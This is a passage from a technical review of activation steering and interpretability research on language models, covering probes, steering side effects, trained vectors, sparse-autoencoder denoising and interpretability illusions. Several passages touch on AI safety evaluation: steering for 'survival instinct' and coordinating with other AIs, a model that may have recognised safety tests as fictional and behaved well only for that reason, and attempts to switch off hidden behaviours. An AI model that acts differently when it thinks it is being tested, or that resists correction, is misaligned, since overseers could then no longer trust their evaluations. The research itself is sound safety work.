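This doesn't show that the model ignores the information in those 12 tokens, as Okcu and colleagues acknowledge. The probe predicted how decided the model was, while the edit was meant to change which action it chose, and the model may well represent these separately. The edit also came late. The model had typically settled on an action halfway through its reasoning, so it could still read its choice from hundreds of earlier, unedited tokens.

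Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight open models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked them to choose the relationship between two shapes from eight options, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which counts both missed and false identifications and gives each option equal weight, so guessing scores about 0.125. Linear probes scored 0.68–0.73, but the models' own answers scored only 0.03–0.34. Mistral 7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

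On three of the models, adding a difference-of-means vector changed the answer from "no constraint" to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, even at the greatest strength used. Random vectors did about as well. A similar vector for whether a whole sketch had too few constraints never worked.

| Study | What a probe could read | Steering succeeded | Random vector | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
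| Okcu and colleagues | How decided the model was (rank correlation 0.77) | 3.6% | 3.6% | A sentence added to the reasoning: 62.5–100% |
| Liang and colleagues | How two shapes are related (macro-F1 0.68–0.73) | 0–7% | 0.5–8% | Fine-tuning on 400 examples: macro-F1 of 0.64–0.70 |

The probes in the geometry study may have computed the relation themselves. When Liang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, it scored 0.48–0.55. A method based on decision trees reached about 0.70 using only the numbers in the sketch. The coordinates of two lines determine whether the lines are parallel, so a probe can compute the answer from any activation that preserves those coordinates in a convenient form. The model may never have represented "parallel" as a separate concept, in which case the vector would have had nothing to change.

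Probes on trained models did much better than probes on random ones, so training must have added something useful. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on several features that depend on the context instead of one shared direction. The push may also have been too weak, since its maximum length was 8 on every model, which may be small compared with a typical activation. Fine-tuning made the models much better at answering, but this doesn't show whether they already represented the relation, since fine-tuning could have taught them either to report it or to work it out for the first time.

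### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering one concept can change another if their directions overlap. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured how much intervening on one behaviour affects others. They represented each behaviour by a plane spanned by two directions, because a single direction captured too little of it. They removed the part of the activation that lay in that plane and measured how much the model's preference between two fixed answers changed, for that behaviour and for the others.

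In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, removing a behaviour's plane changed the log-odds for that behaviour by 3.1–5.0 on average. It changed the log-odds for the other behaviours almost as much, by 3.0–4.7. Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the side effects don't come simply from deleting two dimensions.

The behaviours in this comparison were refusals of five kinds of request. They all involved the same choice between refusing and complying, so they probably affected each other more than unrelated behaviours would. The planes the researchers removed still contained the directions for this shared choice. A fairer test of whether behaviours can be steered separately would remove only what is specific to each one.

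Sharma and colleagues did take out the shared directions before they measured how much the planes overlap. Their measure is

overlap = ½ (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two angles between a pair of planes. It is 0 if the planes are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. Pairs with more overlap tended to affect each other more, but overlap was an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. Some pairs with high overlap had weak effects, and some with low overlap had strong ones.

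The effects were also lopsided. Removing one behaviour's plane could change a second behaviour a lot, while removing the second behaviour's plane had little effect on the first. Overlap alone can't explain this, because it is the same whichever plane is removed. The difference may partly depend on how much of each behaviour the activation contains. In the earlier example with three dimensions, "cat" and "dog" overlap by 0.6, and the passage was mostly about a dog. Removing the cat direction lowered the dog reading by 2.4, but removing the dog direction would lower the cat reading by 3.4. Sharma and colleagues propose that the effects also depend on how closely a behaviour's plane lines up with the directions that determine the final choice. The strongest side effects occurred mainly when both this alignment and the overlap were high. They found broadly similar patterns for sycophancy and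 in models with up to 70 billion parameters, though the effects varied in strength between models.

### Changes in how the answer is written

Steering can also change an answer's style in ways unrelated to the intended behaviour. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters using difference-of-means vectors for 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or being conscientious. A judge model rated steered and unsteered answers from 0 to 2 on 15 aspects of writing, including formality, use of evidence and depth of reasoning. The ratings shifted by a statistically significant amount in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and aspect (86%).

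Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests, more contradictory in 91%, and more metaphorical in 76%. Formality changed less consistently, falling in 46% of the tests and rising in 30%. Reasoning tended to become deeper on Qwen and shallower on Llama and Gemma. Perplexity, the usual check for damaged text, would not detect most of these changes, because its correlation with the ratings was never higher than 0.38.

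The 86% figure shows how widespread the shifts are but not how large. Each test covered hundreds of questions at several steering strengths, so even a small shift could be statistically significant. The judge's ratings are also imprecise. For 12 of the 15 aspects, its agreement with a human rater on the direction of the shift averaged a kappa of only 0.48. Some shifts may be general damage rather than effects of steering towards particular behaviours, since any disturbance could make an answer more ambiguous or contradictory. Testing random vectors would help separate the two, but the researchers compared the steered answers only with unsteered ones.

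To undo a shift, Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector. For formality, they took unsteered answers that the judge had rated 2 and subtracted the average activation of those rated 0. If v_b is the vector for the behaviour and v_d the one for the aspect of writing, the combined edit is

h → h + αv_b ± k|α|v_d.

The correction has a positive sign if steering removed the aspect and a negative sign if steering added it. It grows with the steering strength α, and k sets its relative size.

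The researchers tested this on six aspects, using answers whose rating had gone from one end of the scale to the other. The correction restored the original rating in 78% of cases. It succeeded more often at removing something steering had added (83%) than at restoring something steering had taken away (74%). The success rate was highest for evaluative language (93%) and lowest for repetition (48%). In about 93% of the successful cases, the model still preferred whichever of two fixed answers it had preferred with steering alone. The main exception was adding formality on Qwen, where the figure was 61%.

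These rates are probably higher than a user would get. The researchers tried increasing values of k on each answer and stopped when the rating returned to its original value, so they chose the strength after seeing the result. A user would also have to notice that an aspect had shifted before correcting it. When they checked 484 successful corrections by hand, the researchers found that 74% of the answers had no obvious defects and 16% were repetitive.

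At the layer where the researchers steered, the vectors for behaviours and for aspects of writing were nearly at right angles, so overlap there doesn't seem to cause the side effects on style. The vectors became more aligned, or more opposed, only in later layers. The small overlap at the steered layer may also explain why it made little difference whether the researchers first removed the part of the correction that overlapped with the behaviour vector. Checking that two vectors are at right angles before using one of them therefore doesn't rule out side effects, because later layers can still connect them.

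## Can failures be predicted or reduced?

Researchers have not yet found a property of a steering vector that reliably predicts whether it will work in free text. A classifier can usually predict how a steered answer will turn out from the activations behind its first few tokens. Preventing failures is harder. The largest gain so far came from fixing one fault in one small model, and most other remedies have produced modest gains or have been tested only narrowly.

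### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues used their 1.4 million labelled answers to train a classifier called SteerBoost. Given a prompt, a vector and a strength, it predicts whether the answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. It works as follows:

1. Generate the first six tokens of the answer with the steering vector switched on, and record the activations.
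2. Run the model over the prompt and the same six tokens without the vector, and record the activations again.
3. Compare the two runs at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, and at seven depths from the steered layer to 15 layers later.
4. Give the comparisons to a set of small decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

The steered and unsteered runs process the same tokens, so any difference between the steered activation h̃ and the unsteered activation h comes from the steering vector v. The two most useful comparisons were cos(h̃, v), which measures how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector, and cos(h̃ − h, v), which does the same for the change that steering caused. At the steered layer the change is exactly αv, so the second cosine is 1 for a positive α. It can differ in later layers because their computations also affect the change.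 The direction of the change was more useful than its size, and the first two tokens provided over 75% of the information the trees relied on.

For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost's macro-F1 was about 0.8 on new pairings of prompts with concepts from its training data, and about 0.72 on 30 concepts kept out of training. Random guessing among three outcomes would score about 0.33. Outcomes were harder to predict for probe vectors, with scores of 0.68–0.74 on training concepts and 0.65–0.69 on new ones.

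Over-steering was the easiest outcome to predict. The classifier identified 87–93% of over-steered answers and 68–77% of under-steered ones. It did worst on successful answers, labelling 20–37% of them as under-steered, probably because steering that is just strong enough looks much like steering that is slightly too weak.

Some of this accuracy may come from the strength (α) and length of the vector, which the classifier also receives. A very large α suggests over-steering regardless of the activations. But the classifier kept some of its accuracy when Fan and colleagues left out both numbers, trained it on one kind of vector and tested it on the other.

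SteerBoost's predictions are mainly useful for choosing a steering strength. For each prompt, SteerBoost ranked the strengths by predicted chance of success. The researchers then generated full answers in that order and stopped at the first one that the judge model passed. With up to 20 attempts, this reached about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength and generated about 11% as many tokens. Much of the reduction comes from stopping early. SteerBoost used about 40% as many tokens as working upwards from the weakest strength until an answer succeeded.

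It also did much better than reusing the strength that had worked best for the same concept on other prompts, but that method makes only one attempt per prompt, not 20. Repeated attempts also give a faulty judge more chances to make a mistake. The search can't improve the vector, so a better ranking of strengths won't help if no strength works for a prompt.

### Training the vector on outputs

Hewitt thinks difference-of-means vectors work poorly compared with those gradient descent can find, and cites several comparisons, including his own *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. In that paper's title, the form is the kind of edit, such as adding one vector, and the estimator is the method for finding that vector. One task in his comparison was positive sentiment, but he later switched to negative sentiment because ordinary answers are already slightly positive, which makes the original task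 easy.

Maths problems give a clearer measure, because a program can check the final answer. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck in loops when solving them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it correctly answered only 15.4% of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights on its own correct answers to other problems, and accuracy rose to 39.0–45.5%. This took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough. Training 1,398 weights in random positions gave an accuracy of only 16.3%.

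The weight edit worked largely like adding a steering vector. Training concentrated on one channel in each of the first three layers, a single number that hardly varies from token to token. If that number is always close to 5, changing the weights that multiply it adds nearly the same vector every time. Syed then added three fixed vectors to the unedited model and matched the accuracy of an edit that changed only those channels.

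In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained steering vectors without correct answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the majority. It adjusts about 100,000 numbers, while the model has seven billion weights. With these vectors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.67% on MATH-500, slightly higher than with similar vectors trained on the correct answers. The vectors also transferred to 4,500 problems not used in training. The majority answer is more reliable when more attempts agree, so the method is likely to struggle on problems where the model's answers are scattered. It is also likely to struggle where most attempts share the same mistake.

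These results show that trained vectors can fix real faults, but neither experiment compared them with difference-of-means vectors. Training also needs a target, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. To train a vector for sarcasm, someone has to write sarcastic answers or have a judge score the model's attempts.

### More examples, or better ones

Bas and Novak found that steering improved as they averaged over more examples, but the returns diminish. Suppose again that each example's difference contains a true shift of length 2 and a random part of length 20. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the cosine between the average and the true shift is 0.58 with 50 examples, 0.89 with 400 and 0.97 with 1,600.

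More examples also can't correct a consistent bias, such as when the texts with emoji are all chattier than the texts they're paired with. Matching each pair carefully can matter more than the number of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built one of the most effective directions to date from only four pairs.

### A push that depends on the activation

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradient-based training. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's method from the released logs. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran Qwen on all eight and took the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at one layer. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction, u.

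Astra then changed the vectors that Qwen's neurons write to the residual stream. If neuron j has level m and writes the vector w, it adds mw to the stream, and u·w is how far w extends along the loop direction. The edit is

w → w − α(u·w)u.

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along u. With a larger α, it writes in the opposite direction. Adding up all the edited neurons gives

change to the activation = −αsu,

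where s is the total amount that those neurons were about to write along u. If s is 0.5 and α is 6, the edit subtracts 3 units of u, and the neurons end up writing −2.5 instead of 0.5. If s is 0, the edit does nothing. An ordinary steering vector would push equally hard in both cases.

The rule can push the model towards looping when the neurons would otherwise have pushed away from it. For example, if they would have written −0.5, the edit makes them write 2.5. Choosing neurons that mostly write towards looping makes this less likely.

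Astra tested several versions on maths problems from training sets. Editing every neuron in layers 15 and 19 with α = 1 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. Using a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used α = 6 on the 64 neurons in each layer whose output along u was largest in looping text, and reached 55%.

On MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, this edit raised accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. Astra had designed the edit for maths, but it also raised scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%. Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The edit apparently let Qwen use ability it already had.

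Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, but choosing the neurons and α took about eight hours. Barry replaced the long search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers under linear constraints. The program calculates how much to change each neuron so that the total push away from u is at least δ on looping tokens, and the total push toward or away from u is at most ε on productive ones. Among the solutions that meet these constraints, it chooses one with small changes, which leaves most neurons unchanged. Each solution takes about a minute. Barry tested the results on problems not used for fitting or tuning.

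| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with a direction from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

For the last row, Barry labelled tokens in Qwen's answers with a simple repetition detector, instead of using hand-written texts, and took the difference of means. The resulting direction did only slightly worse than Astra's. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, found Astra's short synthetic texts substantially more effective than Qwen's real answers. Barry's linear program chose the neurons and amounts separately for each direction, which may have compensated for a poorer direction.

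Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that it helps to make the push depend on the activation. They kept Astra's direction and trained a separate "sensing vector" to decide how hard to push along it, which made the edit more effective. In simplified form, the rule is h → h + (b·h)u, where b is the sensing vector and u is Astra's direction. Clamping also adjusts the push to the activation, but it uses the same direction to measure and to push. Using a separate b applies Garg and colleagues' distinction, since the best vector for detecting a loop may not be the best one for ending it.

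Fixed vectors can also achieve much of the same effect. Barry found that a steering vector could replace the edit, and Syed's fixed vectors worked too. When Syed repeated Astra's test with a 32,000-token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's own full-strength edits scored 45.6–45.7%. At 4,000 tokens, Syed's approach scored higher, with 39.5% against 6.7% for Astra's edit. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's at half strength scored 62.2% at the 32,000-token limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. The two edits differ in direction, layer and training as well as in how the push varies, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the variation matters. Since they work better together, they probably don't fix exactly the same problem.

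Qwen's settings also explain part of the problem. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports an audit in which configuration changes recovered much of the lost performance. Like prompting, configuration changes are easier than editing activations and are worth testing first.

Neurons already implement the same idea. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because how strongly it activates depends on the text. Researchers who steer with a neuron's vector usually discard this gate. Astra's edit keeps the gates and changes the vectors they control.

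### Cleaning a vector with a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders can help even when no single feature matches the target. Some methods combine many features into one vector and leave out those that seem irrelevant. Filtering features by their effect on the output, or labelling them from tagged text, only helps someone pick a good individual feature.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) start with the usual two groups of contrasting examples. They run each activation through a sparse autoencoder and find the k features whose average levels differ most between the groups. They set all other features to zero, hoping that the smaller differences are mostly accidents of the sample. They then decode, add back the reconstruction error and calculate a difference of means or a probe from the cleaned activations.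 But adding back the error also puts any noise that the autoencoder failed to capture back into the vector.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts for each of six behaviours. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | Denoised, k = 1,000 | Denoised, best of four values of k |
|---|---|---|---|
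| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 25.7 |

The last column overstates the method's benefit because it uses the best k for each behaviour, chosen after seeing the results. With k fixed at 1,000, denoising adds 11 successes in 300 prompts, and with k = 5,000 the average is slightly lower than without denoising. For probes, the average fell at every fixed k, from 17.3 points to between 12.3 and 16.3. Zhao and colleagues also put noisy features back in growing amounts, and success generally declined, which supports their explanation. But the benefit is small, and the method requires a trained autoencoder for the model.

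Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features by how often they are active instead of how strongly. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of one set of texts and a share q of another. The score for that feature is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the feature is active. The score, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the feature's activity reveals about which set a text came from. A feature that goes from 0% to 10% scores about seven times as high as one that goes from 40% to 50%, although both rise by ten points. A feature that is never active without the concept is a much better sign of it.

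The method chooses features without generating steered answers. It uses the autoencoder's weights to estimate how a push would change every feature's activity, including features that overlap with the chosen ones. It then adds features one at a time, picking whichever should bring the activity closest to that of the target texts rather than just taking the highest-scoring features. It also estimates how far the push would move the model from general text, and rejects features that would move it too far.

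Morise tested the vectors by asking Llama 3.1 8B for one question about a topic, without specifying what kind. Each vector was meant to produce one of seven kinds of question, such as those about causes, consequences or alternatives, and a judge model decided which kind each question matched best. On 200 topics from a separate part of the data, four of the seven vectors produced the intended kind more than 90% of the time at their best strength, and the other three did so about 60–70% of the time. The method beat Zhao and colleagues' denoising on six of the seven kinds. On Gemma 2 9B, it beat denoising on most kinds and an explicit instruction on five.

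Beating an instruction is unusual for steering, and I would be suspicious of it if the task were broader.

The kinds of question overlap, so a judge forced to pick one can mark a reasonable question as wrong. The same judge model also filtered the 10,000–16,000 training texts for each kind, which gives the vectors an advantage if it classifies "causes" or "scope" in an unusual way. The scores for each kind use the best steering strength and the better of two limits on how far steering may move the model from general text, both chosen after the results were known.

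### Pulling activations back to realistic values

Morise's second calculation keeps the features' average activity close to its level in general text. A stricter approach would train a generative model on a large sample of real activations, then use it to move each edited activation to a nearby realistic value before the next layer processes it.

Such a model cannot distinguish the damage in an unusual activation from the intended change, so a strong correction would undo the steering and a weak one would leave the damage in place. The correction is worth using only if it works better than lowering α, which is much simpler and also restores coherence by giving up some of the steering effect.

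The generative model would also have to be very good, since Finlayson and colleagues found that matching the overall statistics of real activations is not enough. Their method, which aims for the next basin, brought only small gains. Curved steering has done better, but mainly on concepts such as weekdays, where researchers know what shape to expect.

### Which gains carry over

Of these methods, only SteerBoost was tested on concepts missing from its training data. A steering vector serves one behaviour, so the closest equivalent is a test on a different task. Astra's edit passed such a test, tripling the score for following instructions. The vectors from Syed and from Vakada and colleagues worked on new maths problems, and Morise's worked on new topics. All of them would need new data or training for a new behaviour.

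Tuning the steering strength finds a better compromise between effect and coherence, but it doesn't change which compromises are possible with a given vector. The comparison of Morise's method with denoised vectors only counted strengths that kept the text fluent and in the form of a question, so the method did improve on the compromises possible with those vectors. Stronger steering still damaged the text. Zhao and colleagues' success rate counts only whether the behaviour appears, so it can't show whether denoising preserves coherence. Correcting shifts in formality or other aspects of style deals with side effects after they appear, and adds a second strength to tune. Astra's edit improved both effect and coherence, but it had an unusual advantage because the behaviour it suppressed was itself a form of incoherence.

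### A procedure for running an intervention

1. Choose the measure of success before the vector, and include coherence in it. If the behaviour has checkable answers, train a vector on them. Otherwise, start with a difference of means from a few hundred closely matched pairs. Write a plain prompt for the same behaviour as a rival.
2. Sweep the strength on a set of development prompts, from no visible effect to nonsense. Express it as a fraction of the typical activation length, so that other people can compare it with their own. Then fix one strength, or a rule for choosing one.
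3. Run the same prompts with no vector and with several random vectors of the same length. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models, and a direction from a published probe worked no better than random ones. Without the random vectors, they could have mistaken general disruption for success.
4. Test on prompts that played no part in the first two steps, and have the model write full answers. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers. Use enough prompts, too. A success rate of 20% on 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and 200 prompts narrow that to about 15–26%.
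5. Report the shares of under-steered, successful and over-steered answers at every strength, next to the same figures for the random vectors and the prompt. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels, especially if successes are rare.

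## What does a successful intervention prove about what the model was thinking?

Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activations changed its answer from 8 legs to 6. The natural conclusion is that the model had been thinking of a spider, in the limited sense that its activations represented the concept and later layers used it to work out the answer. If so, replacing that concept with another should change the answer to fit the new one, as it did here.

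A successful edit is evidence that the model uses the concept, but not proof, because the edit could have produced the predicted answer in some other way. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the edit would produce that answer if the model didn't use the concept. Suppose the edit works 60% of the time if the model uses the concept and 2% of the time if it doesn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the model uses it by 30. If the model can only answer yes or no, and 30% of arbitrary disturbances flip its answer, the same success only doubles the odds. If researchers found the direction by searching for one that gives the predicted answer, the edit was almost bound to succeed whether or not the model uses the concept, so its success is hardly evidence.

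### Controls in the J-space experiments

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers the best case for inferring what a model was thinking from a successful intervention, because it tests several other explanations for why its swaps worked.

J-lens directions are chosen for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect them to change which sport it names. The researchers therefore built concept vectors without the lens, then split them into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part succeeded at naming 59% of the time, against 5% for the remainder, so not just any direction associated with the concept would have worked.

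The comparison is less lopsided than it looks because the researchers scaled both edits to the same size. The J-space part holds 6–7% of the vector's variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Equal scaling makes it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the original vector. The test therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length. But the researchers also injected each part separately, at whichever strength worked best, and asked the model what thought it had detected. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength that the J-space part needed.

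The 5% could still mean that the remainder has a weak effect of its own. To check, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their unedited values in every layer. The remainder's effect on naming fell to zero, so the remainder had affected naming only by causing later layers to change the J-space.

For two-step questions, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept through different clues and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The resulting vector is unlikely to depend on the wording of any one clue or question. Its J-space part held 10–15% of the variance but worked about as often as an ordinary J-lens swap. The remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the J-space amounts fixed.

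Holding those amounts fixed also keeps the original concept in the J-space at full strength, so later layers receive "spider" from the J-space and "ant" from the remainder. The fall to 6% shows that the J-space usually determines the output when the two conflict. It is weaker evidence that the remainder has no effect when they agree.

Swapping the unspoken concept also took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which makes it unlikely that the "ant" direction just contained some "6". In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked considerably better than swapping the capital, which is evidence that the model takes two steps rather than working out both parts of the answer in parallel. A model working in parallel, asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, might add "something French" to "a capital city" to get "Paris". Replacing France with China would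 then give "Beijing" even though the model had never gone from a country to its capital. But if the France and Paris directions both mostly carried a general Frenchness, swapping either one should work about equally well in the same layers.

### What an outside reviewer accepted and doubted

An interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work raised the champagne example and thinks the timing result makes that explanation unlikely. The reviewer's own team repeated many of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B and found that the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts they examined. So the timing argument may hold for Claude's results as a group but not for every question or model.

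The reviewer accepts the main claim, that models have a kind of working memory where they keep intermediate results for later layers to use. Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from arithmetic. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21 first, then 42, and finally 49. Replacing activations at different depths confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where it appeared in the lens. Vectors made from simple averages gave the same order, so the lens alone can't have created the pattern. The experiment in which the model chose between A and B also convinced the reviewer. The full stop at the end of the prompt held "repeat" or "switch", which is hard to explain unless the model was storing a decision there.

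Most of the doubts are about how closely the J-space matches this working memory. A model probably has many concepts that no single token names, and averaging over general text gives noisy directions even for concepts that do have their own token. The noise matters more for editing than for reading, because an edit also adds the direction's error to the activation.

The reviewer is more sceptical of interventions judged by long passages of generated text. In some safety tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and deleting the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The model may have privately recognised the test and behaved well because of it. Alternatively, the edit may have made the model less likely to *write* that the scenario was fake, and the changed text may then have led to the harmful behaviour.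 The reviewer expects part of the effect to be real, but would use the J-lens mainly to form hypotheses and would want to confirm them with other methods.

### Edits that work through a pathway the model doesn't use

An edit can also produce exactly the predicted answer by creating a route that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and demonstrates it in a network small enough to check by hand. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal. The first also equals x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

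The input 3 has hidden numbers (3, 0, 3). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from the input 7 gives (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The network now behaves as if its input were 7, even though the edit didn't change the third number, which carries the input to the output. The edit works because the direction combines the first number, which differs between the two inputs, with the second, which can change the output. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0).

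Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal about which name came first, and that one MLP layer contributes little to this. The researchers nevertheless trained a direction inside that layer to change the signal. They also trained one in the residual stream, where they expected the signal to be. They then tested both again after removing any part that could not affect the output of the next matrix or later layers.

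| What the researchers replaced | Drop in the model's preference for the right name | After removing the unread part | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | – | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

A drop of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Replacing one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, while replacing everything in that layer, including the same direction, slightly helped the model answer correctly. This strongly suggests that editing the trained direction activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 small, each one computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect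 on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues think edits to the residual stream, which include most of the swaps and steering vectors in this field, are less vulnerable.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the findings as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions also classifies genuine directions as illusory. In the toy network, the true direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and editing along this direction keeps only 20% of the effect.

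The arithmetic is right, but it depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, it keeps its full effect. So does the supposedly illusory direction, because this network has only one output number and what is left of any direction must point the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions and the two trained directions gave very different results.

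Wu and colleagues also object that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. This is the weaker of their two further objections, because several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the signal, and no single part would need to switch the answer by itself. Their other objection is that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction might only produce the one answer it was trained on. This objection is a good one, and it applies to any vector trained on a narrow set of prompts.

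### How common are wrong routes in practice?

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that difference-of-means edits, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and trained directions all produce activations unlike those from real text. The difference can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. Which pathway the edit uses matters if the goal is to explain why a chatbot was polite, but it need not matter if the goal is only to make the chatbot politer.

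In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models to make such edits detectable. The models had 124 million to 7 billion parameters and had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but can push the answer either way when an edit takes the activation outside its normal range. If an edit succeeds with the pathways enabled but fails with them disabled, it worked through the wrong mechanism.

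An edited activation's distance from normal ones was a poor warning that the edit had worked for the wrong reason. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored 0.21–0.46 at distinguishing such edits from genuine successes, where 0.5 is chance. The edits that worked for the wrong reason were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen had more success looking further along in the model. Their method reruns an edited prompt while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrinks a lot, the edit relied on abnormal activity. The method scored 0.82–1.00 when individual neurons left their usual range. It was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual, and a refined version fixed this in only some cases.

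Training a direction made the problem far worse. When the pathways were present and visible in individual neurons, 81–100% of the successful edits along trained directions on the pronoun task relied mostly on them. The search selected for directions that worked, whether or not they used the model's own mechanism. Such a search also produced Hewitt's vector that steers towards four tasks at four strengths.

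The planted pathways were designed to be easy to activate, so these figures don't show how often real models contain anything similar. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on the "is" or "are" task in one setting, where Liu and Chen had barred the search from using the direction that normally carries the answer. Ordinary edits don't have this restriction, but the result is a reason to be careful with trained directions. Difference-of-means vectors and J-lens directions are safer in this respect, because nobody searches for the ones that give a particular answer on the test.

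### How much of the effect belongs to the label?

Even an edit that uses the model's normal mechanism may be mislabeled. *SteerCheck* examined a difference-of-means vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, so that it would stick to the truth when a user was wrong. It compared the vector's effect with those of 960 other directions, some random and some built from the same activations, each scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

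| Cosine similarity to the steering vector | Effect, as a share of the vector's own |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

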